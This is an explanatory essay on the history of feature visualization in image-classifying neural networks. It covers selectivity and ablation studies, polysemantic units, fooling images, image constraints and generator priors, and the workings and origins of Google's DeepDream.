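Even a unit that matches a concept well may not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units with the clearest preferences were the most important ones. They gave each unit a class selectivity score:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

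Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for one class and 2 for the others scores 0.5. The score is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

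Removing the more selective units did not do more damage than removing others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units was also no worse than removing others.

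Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units or on optimal inputs for single units, including activation maximization, "may be misleading". The warning is reasonable for anyone who takes a striking picture as a sign that the unit is important, but it doesn't mean that the picture is wrong about what activates the unit. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A perfect curve detector would have a class selectivity near zero if curves were about equally common in every class.

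In a reply the same year, Zhou and colleagues looked at the damage to each class separately. Removing their bed unit had barely changed overall accuracy but had hurt accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels, and they found similar effects for other units. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points. In a network with 365 classes, that loss by itself lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points, and gains in other classes can offset it. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

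Some of these losses would occur by chance, because the researchers picked the worst-affected of 365 classes for each unit. They controlled for this well by removing random directions instead, which did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing single units. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's Network Dissection scores, which class its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right for 39% of the units in networks it had not seen. The scores therefore contained information about what a network used a unit for, though most of the predictions were wrong.

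This explains how Morcos and colleagues could miss the importance of selective units in a network with 1,000 classes. It explains less about their two smaller networks, where losing 50 points of accuracy on one of ten classes would lower overall accuracy by five points. Redundancy is another possible reason, since removing one unit has little effect if several have the same function. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers removed many units cumulatively, and selectivity then appeared mildly beneficial.

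### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit tests a network that has already learned to work with that unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* instead reports experiments that changed how selective units became during training, by adding a term to the training objective that penalized or rewarded class selectivity. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, a penalty reduced average class selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12, with accuracy about the same as without any penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% in the most extreme case.

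The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. To check, the researchers searched for the mixtures with the highest class selectivity and found that these had become less selective too. So these networks did not need strongly class-selective units, at least for sorting images into categories.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible partial explanation for why ordinary training produces class-selective units. The study followed a ResNet-50 as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Class selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training images, then fell quickly in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Penalizing selectivity from the start made the trained network significantly less accurate, whereas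 penalizing it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. In most of the network, then, class-selective units seem to be partly left over from an early stage of learning. In the last group of layers, however, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to several concepts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied the output unit for grocery stores in a version of AlexNet. This unit has to respond to rows of produce, a cashier and a storefront seen from the parking lot. An image optimized from noise may blend pieces of these scenes into something that looks like none of them.

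To separate the scenes, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the training photographs of each class into ten clusters according to how they activated a high layer of the network. They averaged 15 photographs near the center of each cluster and started the optimization from that average instead of from noise. This gave separate pictures of produce and storefronts and, for the bell pepper unit, of red and green peppers. The averaged photographs influenced the final pictures, but the results still showed that one picture per unit left things out.

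Produce and storefronts are related, but some units respond to several unrelated things. These units are called polysemantic, by analogy with words that have several meanings. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the possibility of such units to 1981 work by Geoffrey Hinton, and finds an early example in the supplementary material of the 2016 paper. *Feature Visualization* made the idea better known with a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. It took such units as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets."

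The optimized images for the GoogLeNet unit show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, which suggests separate causes of activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) therefore rejects the explanation that the unit responds to something cats and cars share, such as a rounded outline.

A single picture can easily hide this. Gradient ascent finds one peak, and if that peak is a cat's face, the image may show no car. A short row of top-activating photographs can mislead in the same way, as with the ResNet-50 unit whose snow scenes displace the dog-like animals. *Feature Visualization* revealed the cats, foxes and cars by rewarding variety among the images, as it had with the fur unit. But rewarding variety can also add irrelevant details, so one still has to compare the results with real photographs.

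A label can also hide other things a unit responds to. Network Dissection allows a unit to match several concepts, but Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring one for their analysis. A unit labeled "horse" may therefore also detect dogs, and the longer paper shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both. Another unit in the same network responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

Polysemantic units also make it harder to work out how a network computes its answer. Olah and colleagues point out that when one unit with five meanings connects to another, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it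 has units by using overlapping combinations of units.

If that is right, pictures of well-chosen directions should be clearer than pictures of units. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) gives an example from an ImageNet classifier. The images that most activated one unit showed apples and sports, and a net-like pattern dominated three of them. The image synthesized for the unit was uninterpretable. The researchers found two directions in the same layer that separated the unit's meanings, and the images synthesized for them looked more like the photographs in each group.

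## 2013–2017: how constraints made the pictures recognizable

Erhan and colleagues (2009) and Le and colleagues (2012) got readable pictures by fixing only the image's norm. When researchers tried this on large ImageNet classifiers, they mostly got images that looked like colored static. From 2013 on, they found ways to steer the optimization toward recognizable images and began to disagree about how much of such an image comes from the network.

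### Images that fooled classifiers

A classifier can be almost certain about an image in which a person recognizes nothing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced thousands of such images, mainly with a program that imitates evolution. The program kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran it through the classifier. The altered image replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher.

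The researchers stored the images in two ways. In one, every pixel was a separate number, so random changes produced static. In the other, a small formula calculated each pixel's color from its position, which favors symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used such formulas to breed recognizable pictures by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers hoped that selecting images by a classifier's scores would produce recognizable pictures too.

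They did not. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the program needed fewer than 50 generations to find unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. The results for a version of AlexNet were more mixed:

| Images | AlexNet's median confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved pixel by pixel (20,000 generations) | 21.6% |
| Evolved as formulas (5,000 generations) | 88.1% |
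| All real test photographs | 60.3% |
| Real test photographs it classified correctly | 86.7% |

Even the pixel-by-pixel method found static that scored at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognizable images that scored 99.99%.

The researchers' leading explanation is that training a classifier only requires it to tell the training classes apart. The network divides the space of all possible images, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that photographs of that class occupy. An image deep inside the region gets a high score even if it is nothing like a photograph.

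The fooling images often contained recognizable details of the object the network had labeled. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A person who knows the label can often find these details, but would not have guessed the label from them. Some of the patterns also carried over between networks. Out of 1,000 possible labels, AlexNet chose the same one as GoogLeNet for 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet.

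Retraining the networks with fooling images as an extra class helped only sometimes. The researchers repeatedly retrained the digit network, but the program could still fool the fifteenth version with a median confidence of 99.15%. For AlexNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images into the new class, so it had apparently learned to recognize the style of images the formulas produced. The researchers entered some of the images in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, and the images won an award.

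A fooling image is a correct but unhelpful answer to the question of what a unit responds to. It activates the unit strongly, but we can learn little from it about how the unit behaves on photographs.

### Activation minus a penalty

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and R(x) is a penalty that is large for images with properties the researchers want to avoid. The program now looks for the best compromise between a high activation and a low penalty.

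In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made pictures for the output units of an ImageNet classifier, using the penalty λ‖x‖², a constant times the squared norm of the image. The classifier was trained with labels, so they knew in advance which output unit stood for which class and did not have to search for units as Le and colleagues had. They started from a blank image and added the average training photograph to the result. Viewers can make out dogs' faces, foxes' ears and cup handles in the pictures, often repeated several times.

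They maximized the class score instead of the class probability because maximizing probabilities gave them poorer pictures. The probability of "goose" can rise because the image looks more like a goose or because it looks less like everything else. Maximizing the score has a drawback too. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimized for the hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to also activate the unit for the similar-looking impala, so it may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit.

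The norm penalty discourages extreme pixel values, but it cannot tell static from a smooth shape with the same norm. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, therefore added other constraints. After a step of gradient ascent, their program could alter the image in up to four ways:

- It shrank every pixel value slightly, which has the same effect as the norm penalty.
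- It blurred the image a little, to suppress fine-grained patterns.
- It set the faintest pixels to zero, so that the background would stay empty.
- It set to zero the pixels that contributed least to the unit's activation.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, penalized differences between neighboring pixels directly. Their penalty, called total variation, is proportional to

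R(x) = Σ [(x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels, and x_right and x_below are each pixel's neighbors to the right and below. The standard choice, β = 1, produced isolated spikes in the images. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but made the images blurrier. Mahendran and Vedaldi normally used 2, and they also capped the brightness of each pixel.

Smoothing suppresses real edges along with the noise, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) acknowledges. Google researchers introduced an alternative, called jitter, in the work that became known as DeepDream. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels. Static that activates a unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's sampling grid loses its effect when shifted, while a larger shape keeps most of its effect. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

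*Feature Visualization* uses a longer sequence of transformations. In each of 2,560 steps, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It also represents the image as a sum of waves instead of as separate pixels, and scales the waves so that the search changes the finer ones more slowly. This affects which image the search reaches, but not which image produces the highest activation. The article leaves open whether representing the image this way counts as a constraint.

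### An example with two pixels

An invented unit that sees only two pixels shows what a smoothness penalty can do. Let the pixel values be a and b. Every two-pixel image is a mixture of a smooth pattern, in which the pixels are equal, and a difference pattern, in which one is as far above zero as the other is below it. The amounts of the two patterns are

s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

Suppose the unit's activation is 3d + s and images are limited to norm 1, so that d² + s² = 1. The activation is highest, at 3.16, when d = 0.95 and s = 0.32. This image is a bright pixel next to a dark one, and the difference pattern accounts for 90% of its energy (the sum of its squared values).

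Subtracting 10d², which for two pixels is a total variation penalty with β = 2, lowers the old image's score to 3.16 − 9 = −5.84. The unit is unchanged, but the best image now has d = 0.14 and s = 0.99. It is 98% smooth, with two bright pixels, and its activation is only 1.42.

For comparison, take another unit that has the opposite preference, with activation d + 3s.

| Activation of the unit | Penalty | Best pixel values | Energy in the difference pattern | Activation reached |
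|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3d + s | None | 0.89 and −0.45 | 90% | 3.16 |
| 3d + s | 10d² | 0.80 and 0.60 | 2% | 1.42 |
| d + 3s | None | 0.89 and 0.45 | 10% | 3.16 |
| d + 3s | 10d² | 0.74 and 0.68 | 0.2% | 3.04 |

With the penalty, the two units have almost the same picture, and a viewer would probably conclude that both detect evenly bright patches. But the penalty lowers the activation of the unit that prefers contrast by more than half, and that of the other unit by only 4%. It would therefore help to print two activations beside each picture, the one the picture produces and the one the unit reaches without constraints.

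The smooth picture is still informative about the unit that computes 3d + s, even though this unit gives the difference pattern d three times the weight of the smooth pattern s. Neighboring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so s tends to vary more than d. Suppose that, across a set of photographs, the two vary independently and the standard deviation of s is ten times that of d. Then s accounts for about 92% of the variance in the unit's activation. The smooth picture is therefore more useful for explaining why the activation differs from one photograph to the next, but it is misleading about which possible input activates the unit most.

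Something like this may happen in real networks. Yosinski and colleagues found that, among edge filters in the first layer of AlexNet-like networks, the five that respond to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on photographs, while the five that respond to the finest averaged 5.4. To use both, the next layer may need larger weights for the fine patterns, just as the invented unit has a larger weight for d. Gradient ascent follows those weights, so it would fill an image with fine detail that photographs contain only faintly. Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative. *Feature Visualization* suggests that the fine detail could also come from checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which networks produce when they skip pixels or pool neighboring responses.

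### An image generator as the constraint

Hand-written penalties can make an image smooth, but they contain no information about what dogs or lamps look like. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) replaced most of these penalties with a learned prior, a second network trained to produce realistic images.

This generator, G, takes a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, and outputs an image. It was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations they produced in one of the later layers of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. It was also trained to fool another network that was learning to tell reconstructions from real photographs.

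To picture a unit, Nguyen and colleagues kept both the generator and the classifier fixed and searched for the best code y:

y* = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The program changes the code instead of the pixels, so it can only find images that the generator can produce. The program also keeps each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. The resulting images were far more realistic than earlier ones, with whole table lamps and birds in natural colors, but faces of people and animals came out badly.

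The pictures depended heavily on the choice of generator. Generators trained on the activations of CaffeNet's convolutional layers mostly produced repeated fragments, while those trained on the later layers produced whole objects. The pictures also looked best when the classifier was CaffeNet. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, although both classify photographs more accurately. The researchers suspected that the generator suited networks similar to the one it was trained with, or that the search works less well in deeper networks. In either case, a poor picture isn't a sign that the network has learned poor features.

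### Who chose the settings

Each of these constraints has settings, such as the width of the blur or the size of the penalty, and researchers usually chose them by looking at the resulting images. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and selected four that complemented each other. The combination they considered best overall shrank the pixel values very slightly, blurred the image every fourth step and used neither of the steps that set pixels to zero. They also hand-picked the images in their main figures to show how diverse and interpretable the pictures could be, but they published an image for every channel of all five convolutional layers in a supplement.

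In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues likewise tried random settings and kept those that gave "the highest quality images". They explained that the true goal of activation maximization is to produce images that people can interpret. They also found no correlation between how strongly a unit was activated and how recognizable its picture was. A program that only measures activation therefore can't identify the recognizable images, and someone has to judge them by eye.

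Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 volunteers, who did not know this line of research, pairs of images made with no constraint, a weak one or a strong one, and asked which image's content was easier to understand. The images were reconstructions of photographs from a layer's activations, a technique related to activation maximization. The volunteers preferred at least a weak constraint for every layer tested, and a strong one for the deepest layers. The study is reasonable evidence that constraints make images easier to read, but the volunteers could not judge whether the images accurately showed what the network represented. Researchers later ran experiments on that question, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes one of them as finding that synthesized images gave people no better insight than real examples.

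Mahendran and Vedaldi also avoided picking out interpretable units, and showed the first ones in each layer instead. Some of the pictures suggested objects or parts of objects, but the researchers found most of them hard to interpret clearly. These pictures probably represent typical units better than the hand-picked ones do.

### Removing artifacts or adding expectations

*Feature Visualization*, whose authors made some of the best-known pictures, describes the problem as a trade-off. It places the methods on a spectrum from optimization without constraints, which produces "a kind of neural network optical illusion", to real photographs from a dataset. Stronger constraints make a synthesized image more realistic, but also more likely to contain things that merely accompany what the unit detects. The article says that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but that one may not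 be able to tell what came from the network and what came from the prior.

In *I know it when I see it* (2017), the media scholar Fabian Offert argues that people think of looking at a picture as a direct, intuitive way to understand a network, but that someone has already interpreted the network for them. He calls the constraints that make the pictures recognizable a "pre-interpretation", because they translate the network's internal states into terms borrowed from natural images. Those states may have no equivalent in human concepts. He recommends that researchers who need pictures show many at once instead of single images.

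Offert's main example is a project by Gabriel Goh, who used the 2016 image generator on a Yahoo network that detects pornography. The images that the network scored as least pornographic were pleasant landscapes with hills and streams. Goh thought Yahoo had probably used such scenes as the examples of acceptable images in training. Offert takes this as a case of human bias, since someone had chosen a specific kind of scenery to represent "not pornographic", which has no particular appearance. He may well be right, but the pictures alone aren't enough to establish this, because the generator could only draw the kinds of things it had learned to draw. Checking it would require the training images, which Yahoo did not release.

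Offert and Bell (2020) make a stronger claim in *Perceptual bias and technical metapictures*, that the more legible one of these images is, the less it represents how the network sees. In their view, the static is closest to what a unit has learned, and the recognizable pictures illustrate it. The two-pixel example partly supports this claim, since the penalty did hide the unit's response to contrast. But the claim goes too far. If photographs contain little contrast between neighboring pixels, the legible picture represents the unit's behavior on photographs better than the unconstrained one.

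Mahendran and Vedaldi defend constraints by arguing that training leaves a network's behavior on unnatural images essentially unspecified. Since people use these networks on natural images, they see comparatively little reason to study the rest. This is a good argument if the aim is to understand how a classifier sorts ordinary photographs, but it is weaker if the aim is security. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues had warned that someone might use fooling images to get past a face recognition system, and a method that produces only natural-looking pictures would not reveal that weakness.

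Another defense is that there is no neutral alternative. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues expresses this in terms of probability. For an output unit that stands for the class y,

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + constant

The classifier provides p(y | x), the probability of the class given the image, and the constraint stands in for p(x), the probability of the image itself. Leaving out the constraint amounts to assuming that every possible image, including static, is equally likely, which is a much worse assumption than smoothness. The norm penalty amounts to assuming that each pixel varies around its average independently of its neighbors, which is also false. On this view, a constrained picture shows a likely image of the class, given the classifier and the assumptions about images. That is worth knowing, but the picture depends on both the network and the assumptions,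 and a viewer can't tell from the picture alone what each contributed.

### Telling the network's contribution from the constraint's

Across three studies that used versions of AlexNet, the researchers' conclusions changed along with their constraints. In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune inferred from the repeated elements in their fooling images that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features "rather than the global structure of objects". A year later, Yosinski and colleagues suggested that earlier constraints may have been too weak. Their images included beetles whose structure extended over more than 100 pixels, although the blur affected only nearby pixels. In 2016, using the generator, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even the output layer captures a great deal of global structure.

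The argument about the beetles is good and applies more widely. If a constraint neither favors nor discourages some property of a picture, that property probably came from the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the same reasoning when large green areas appeared in some of their reconstructions. Their smoothness penalty treats all colors alike, so they attributed the green to the networks.

A generator trained on photographs favors whole objects in natural colors, so those features could come from the generator or from the network being pictured. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. For one network they cut the altered images into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the color channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They then used the same generator as before to make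 pictures for the output units. The units for ordinary classes often gave coherent objects in realistic colors. The units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, wrong colors or washed-out details, depending on the network.

The generator was the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that layout, color and sharpness in the pictures depend on what a unit has learned. But the researchers made conspicuous changes to whole images, tested only output units in networks built like CaffeNet, and judged the results by eye. The generator could still be adding a plausible muzzle to the picture of a unit that responds only to fur.

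A second experiment tested why some pictures showed patches of texture instead of whole objects. For five classes, including school buses and tabby cats, the researchers moved all the photographs showing a standard view into new classes and retrained the network. Pictures made from the units for the new classes showed complete buses and cats, while those made from the units for the remaining photographs did not. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs had shown a standard view, compared with 49% for bramblings, a kind of bird whose pictures had been coherent from the start. In these cases, the fragmentary pictures reflected the photographs the network had learned from.

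Nguyen and colleagues conceded in their 2019 survey that a powerful prior may carry a higher risk of producing misleading pictures, and they called for more rigorous ways of evaluating the pictures. Researchers used the pictures most convincingly when they treated them as suggestions and then checked real images. In one example from the survey, researchers searched for images that would make a photo-captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without any birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

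Offert and Bell used the pictures in a similar way, despite their criticism. They synthesized images for the "fence" unit of a later ImageNet classifier and saw what looked like people behind the fences. They then checked the 1,300 training photographs of fences and found a few such scenes. Their images for "sunglasses" showed landscapes reflected in the lenses, and the training photographs included many close-ups with reflections. They had at first taken the landscapes for deserts, but the photographs did not support this.

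## 2015–2018: DeepDream in research, the press and art

Three years after newspapers printed the picture of Google's cat, another set of pictures from the company spread much further. They were ordinary photographs covered with eyes, dogs' heads and pagodas. Google engineers had made them with a variant of activation maximization that they soon named DeepDream. Within weeks, people had used it to make hundreds of thousands more pictures.

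### Amplifying a whole layer

To picture a single unit, a researcher picks the unit and usually starts from noise. With DeepDream, one picks a whole layer and usually starts from a photograph. The program then alters the photograph so that whatever the layer already responds to becomes more pronounced. Google's code, a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, does this with GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier:

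1. The program makes four versions of the photograph, each 1.4 times as large as the one before, and begins with the smallest.
2. It runs this version through the network as far as the chosen layer and records every activation there.
3. It calculates which changes to the pixels would make the layer's activations larger overall, and changes the pixels in that direction by an average of 1.5 brightness levels out of 255.
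4. It does steps 2 and 3 ten times, shifting the image by a random distance each time (the jitter that later methods also used).
5. It enlarges the details it has added, puts them onto the next larger version of the photograph, and goes through steps 2 to 4 again, until it reaches full size.

A unit responds to patterns of a certain size in pixels. The program starts with the smallest version of the photograph, where a pattern of that size covers a large part of the scene, so it draws big dogs first and then adds smaller ones, often inside the big ones. To make the zooming videos, the program enlarges the center of the finished picture by about 5%, processes the result in the same way, and repeats this for as many frames as the user wants.

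Write aᵢ(x) for one activation in the layer, meaning the output of one channel at one position, when the input is the image x. The program tries to increase

L(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ(x)²

by following the gradient

∇L(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) ∇aᵢ(x)

Here ∇aᵢ(x) is the pattern of pixel changes that raises activation i fastest. DeepDream adds up these patterns across the whole layer, weighting each by its activation, so an activation of 10 counts ten times as much as an activation of 1, and an activation of 0 doesn't count. In ordinary activation maximization, the chosen unit has a weight of 1 and every other unit has a weight of 0, whatever the starting image contains.

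The weighting favors what is already in the photograph, but only at first. Suppose a photograph of a skyline activates a building channel at 5 and a dog channel at 1, and the two don't affect each other. Each step raises an activation by a percentage of its current size, and the percentage is larger for channels that react more sharply to small changes in the pixels. Suppose it is 10% for the building channel and 20% for the dog channel.

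| Steps | Building channel | Dog channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 33.6 | 38.3 |
| 40 | 226 | 1,470 |

After 10 steps the picture mostly shows more buildings, and after 40 it mostly shows dogs. Real activations interact and can't grow like this forever, but real pictures also drift away from the photograph. *Informing Artificial Intelligence Generative Techniques using Cognitive Theories of Human Creativity* (2018) describes how features first grow where traces of them already exist, such as arcs around a person's eye, while a long run eventually pushes every region toward something the layer responds to. According to Google's notebook, when the program keeps zooming into its own output, the original image becomes irrelevant and some patterns return more often than others.

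Choosing a lower layer adds strokes and ornaments, which make a photograph look like an Impressionist painting, and choosing a higher layer adds eyes, heads and buildings.

A dog's head in one of these pictures shows that something in the layer responds to parts of dogs. It doesn't show which unit does, or whether any single unit does, because the program sums over the whole layer. The picture therefore can't support even the weak claim that some input strongly drives a particular unit. Chris Olah, who helped to publish DeepDream, made a similar distinction in Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) between showing what individual neurons do and showing "what is 'interesting to the network' as in DeepDream."

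### Dumbbells with arms

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented the pictures on Google's research blog in June. The post is best known for its altered photographs, but it opens with pictures of single classes, such as bananas. The engineers made these by optimizing an image that began as noise, with a constraint that kept neighboring pixels similar. They argued that such pictures let people check what a network has learned. For example, a network should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its color doesn't matter. A picture optimized for the fork class may show whether the network has learned this.

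The engineers gave dumbbells as an example of a failure, because the pictures showed them with muscular arms attached. They wrote that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell" and suggested a reason: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

The constraint on neighboring pixels doesn't favor arms over anything else smooth, so the arms probably came from the network. They are good evidence that adding an arm raised the score for "dumbbell". But the engineers' explanation was about the training photographs, and they didn't report looking through those photographs to check it.

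Optimization adds anything that raises the score, whether or not it is necessary, so the pictures also don't show that the network needed an arm to recognize a dumbbell. Suppose a dumbbell on the floor scores 20, a dumbbell in someone's hand scores 23, and the network labels anything that scores above 10 a dumbbell. The network would recognize the dumbbell on the floor, but the optimized picture would still include an arm.

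One could test directly whether the network relies on arms to recognize dumbbells, either by showing it dumbbells without arms and counting how many it misses, or by showing it arms without dumbbells and counting how often it labels them "dumbbell". Mordvintsev and colleagues reported neither test. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) applies the second kind of test to ImageNet classes. It calls a feature harmful if the feature is enough to trigger a class when the object is absent, as when a classifier labels a bird feeder with no birds "hummingbird".

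Later work doesn't settle why dumbbells had arms in the images from Google's 2015 network. The supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) lists "dumbbell" among the classes with a reported spurious feature, but the list gives only class names. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five models that answer questions about images. For each class, GPT-4 proposed 32 cues that might mislead a model, and the researchers measured how much each cue's presence affected recognition of the object. The strongest cues for dumbbells were kettlebells, yoga blocks, floor tiles and fitness trackers, with effects of 6 to 12.7 percentage points. Fitness trackers had the largest effect, and people usually wear them on their wrists, so arms may have contributed. But these models are very different from Google's 2015 network, so the results can't explain its images.

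Other writers soon left out the engineers' "maybe". According to Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence’s Dreams Look Like*, arms were often found in pictures of dumbbells, and the discovery had helped to refine Google's image processing. The engineers had written only that visualization can help to correct such mistakes. In *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the art historian Emily Spratt also treated the diagnosis as established, writing that the network had determined that the arm was an essential part of a dumbbell.

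An article in The Conversation went further and used the dumbbell picture to draw a conclusion about neural networks in general. It argued that networks cannot tell what is necessary to a concept from what merely accompanies it, and compared the dumbbell to a belief that cherries occur only on top of ice cream sundaes. The conclusion may be right, but the picture is poor evidence for it, because a network that made this distinction perfectly well when recognizing objects could still have produced the arm.

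### Why there were so many dogs

Mordvintsev and colleagues said that animals appeared in their pictures because the network had learned mostly from images of animals. The dogs have a more specific explanation. In an essay on DeepDream and the history of taxonomy, Hawranke and Scherffig describe how the organizers of the annual ImageNet competition replaced 90 of its categories with dog breeds in 2012, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. That year, 120 of the 1,000 categories were dog breeds. Dogs also made up five of the ten categories with the most photographs, and the Yorkshire terrier had the most of all.

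The digital art organization Rhizome published much the same explanation in July 2015 and credited a Reddit user with identifying the training data. It also suggested why so many of the dogs were only heads. One team in the 2012 competition had noted that dogs' heads are easier to detect than their bodies, which bend into many shapes, and had written a program that looked for eyes and noses. GoogLeNet didn't use that program, but heads may have been useful to it for the same reason.

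If the training photographs explain the dogs, then a network that learned from different photographs should produce something else. People tried this with several networks:

| Training photographs | What DeepDream added |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, with 120 dog breeds | Dogs' heads, eyes, birds |
| MIT's Places collection of scenes | Buildings and landscapes |
| CompCars, a collection of car photographs | Parts of cars |
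| Album covers, including a category for skulls | Skulls in place of faces |

Google's own post included pictures from a version of GoogLeNet trained on the Places dataset. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016) reported the CompCars result. The artist Mario Klingemann trained the network on album covers.

This works as an informal control experiment. The Places comparison is the most useful because it changed the training photographs but kept the algorithm and the type of network. Buildings replaced the dogs, so the dogs can't have come from the algorithm alone. But nobody counted dogs or buildings across a fixed set of starting photographs, and people published the pictures they found striking. The post also attributed the towers and pagodas that grew along horizons to the starting photographs, without explaining which network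 had produced them. A reader could easily have thought that the same network produced both the animals in clouds and the pagodas on horizons.

The comparison also can't show why training on ImageNet led to so many dogs in the images. The training set contained many photographs of dogs, but the network was also trained to distinguish breeds such as the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute, which takes detailed features of fur and faces. Hawranke and Scherffig mention both reasons. One could separate them by training a network on the same photographs with a single label, "dog", for all 120 breeds. If dogs then became rare in its DeepDream images, the breed distinctions would have been the main cause.

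In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a proper test with a retraining experiment that separated out the standard views of five classes. Only 4% of the photographs in one of these classes, the Irish terrier, showed a standard view, which may help explain why their pictures of dog classes rarely showed a dog on four legs. They pictured single output units, not whole layers, but their result makes it more plausible that the contents of a DeepDream picture also reflect the details of the training set.

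### From a sleepless night to an auction

Alexander Mordvintsev worked on filtering spam and pornography out of search results at Google's Zurich office, and studied neural networks in the time Google allowed for side projects. Miller's *DeepDream* recounts that Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on May 18, 2015, thinking he had heard an intruder. He checked the terrace door, then sat down to write the program. He started with a picture of a cat and a beagle and gave the network only the part with the cat. The resulting creature had two sets of eyes on its head and another on its haunches. He posted several pictures on an internal website, and colleagues in California, where it was still afternoon, passed them around.

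Mordvintsev gave the art blogger Jason Bailey a slightly different account. In *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, Bailey (2019) quotes him as saying that he woke from a nightmare and had been trying to get a network to add realistic detail to a photograph. The network added details, but not the ones he expected. One early image in the article is dated May 16, two days before the night in Miller's story, so either one of the dates is wrong or the experiments began a little earlier.

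In June someone leaked one of Google's pictures on Reddit. The picture, later known as the "puppyslug", showed a creature that was part squirrel, part slug and part dog. The caption said only that a computer had created it "on its own". Vice reported that some users suspected a hoax by a human artist, while others cited research papers to argue that the repeated eyes and patterns were typical of an algorithm. Nobody could find where the image came from by searching for it. Vice's inside source called the image one engineer's personal joke. The caption was wrong to say "on its own", because a person has to choose the photograph, the network, the layer and the number of steps, and then decide which result to show.

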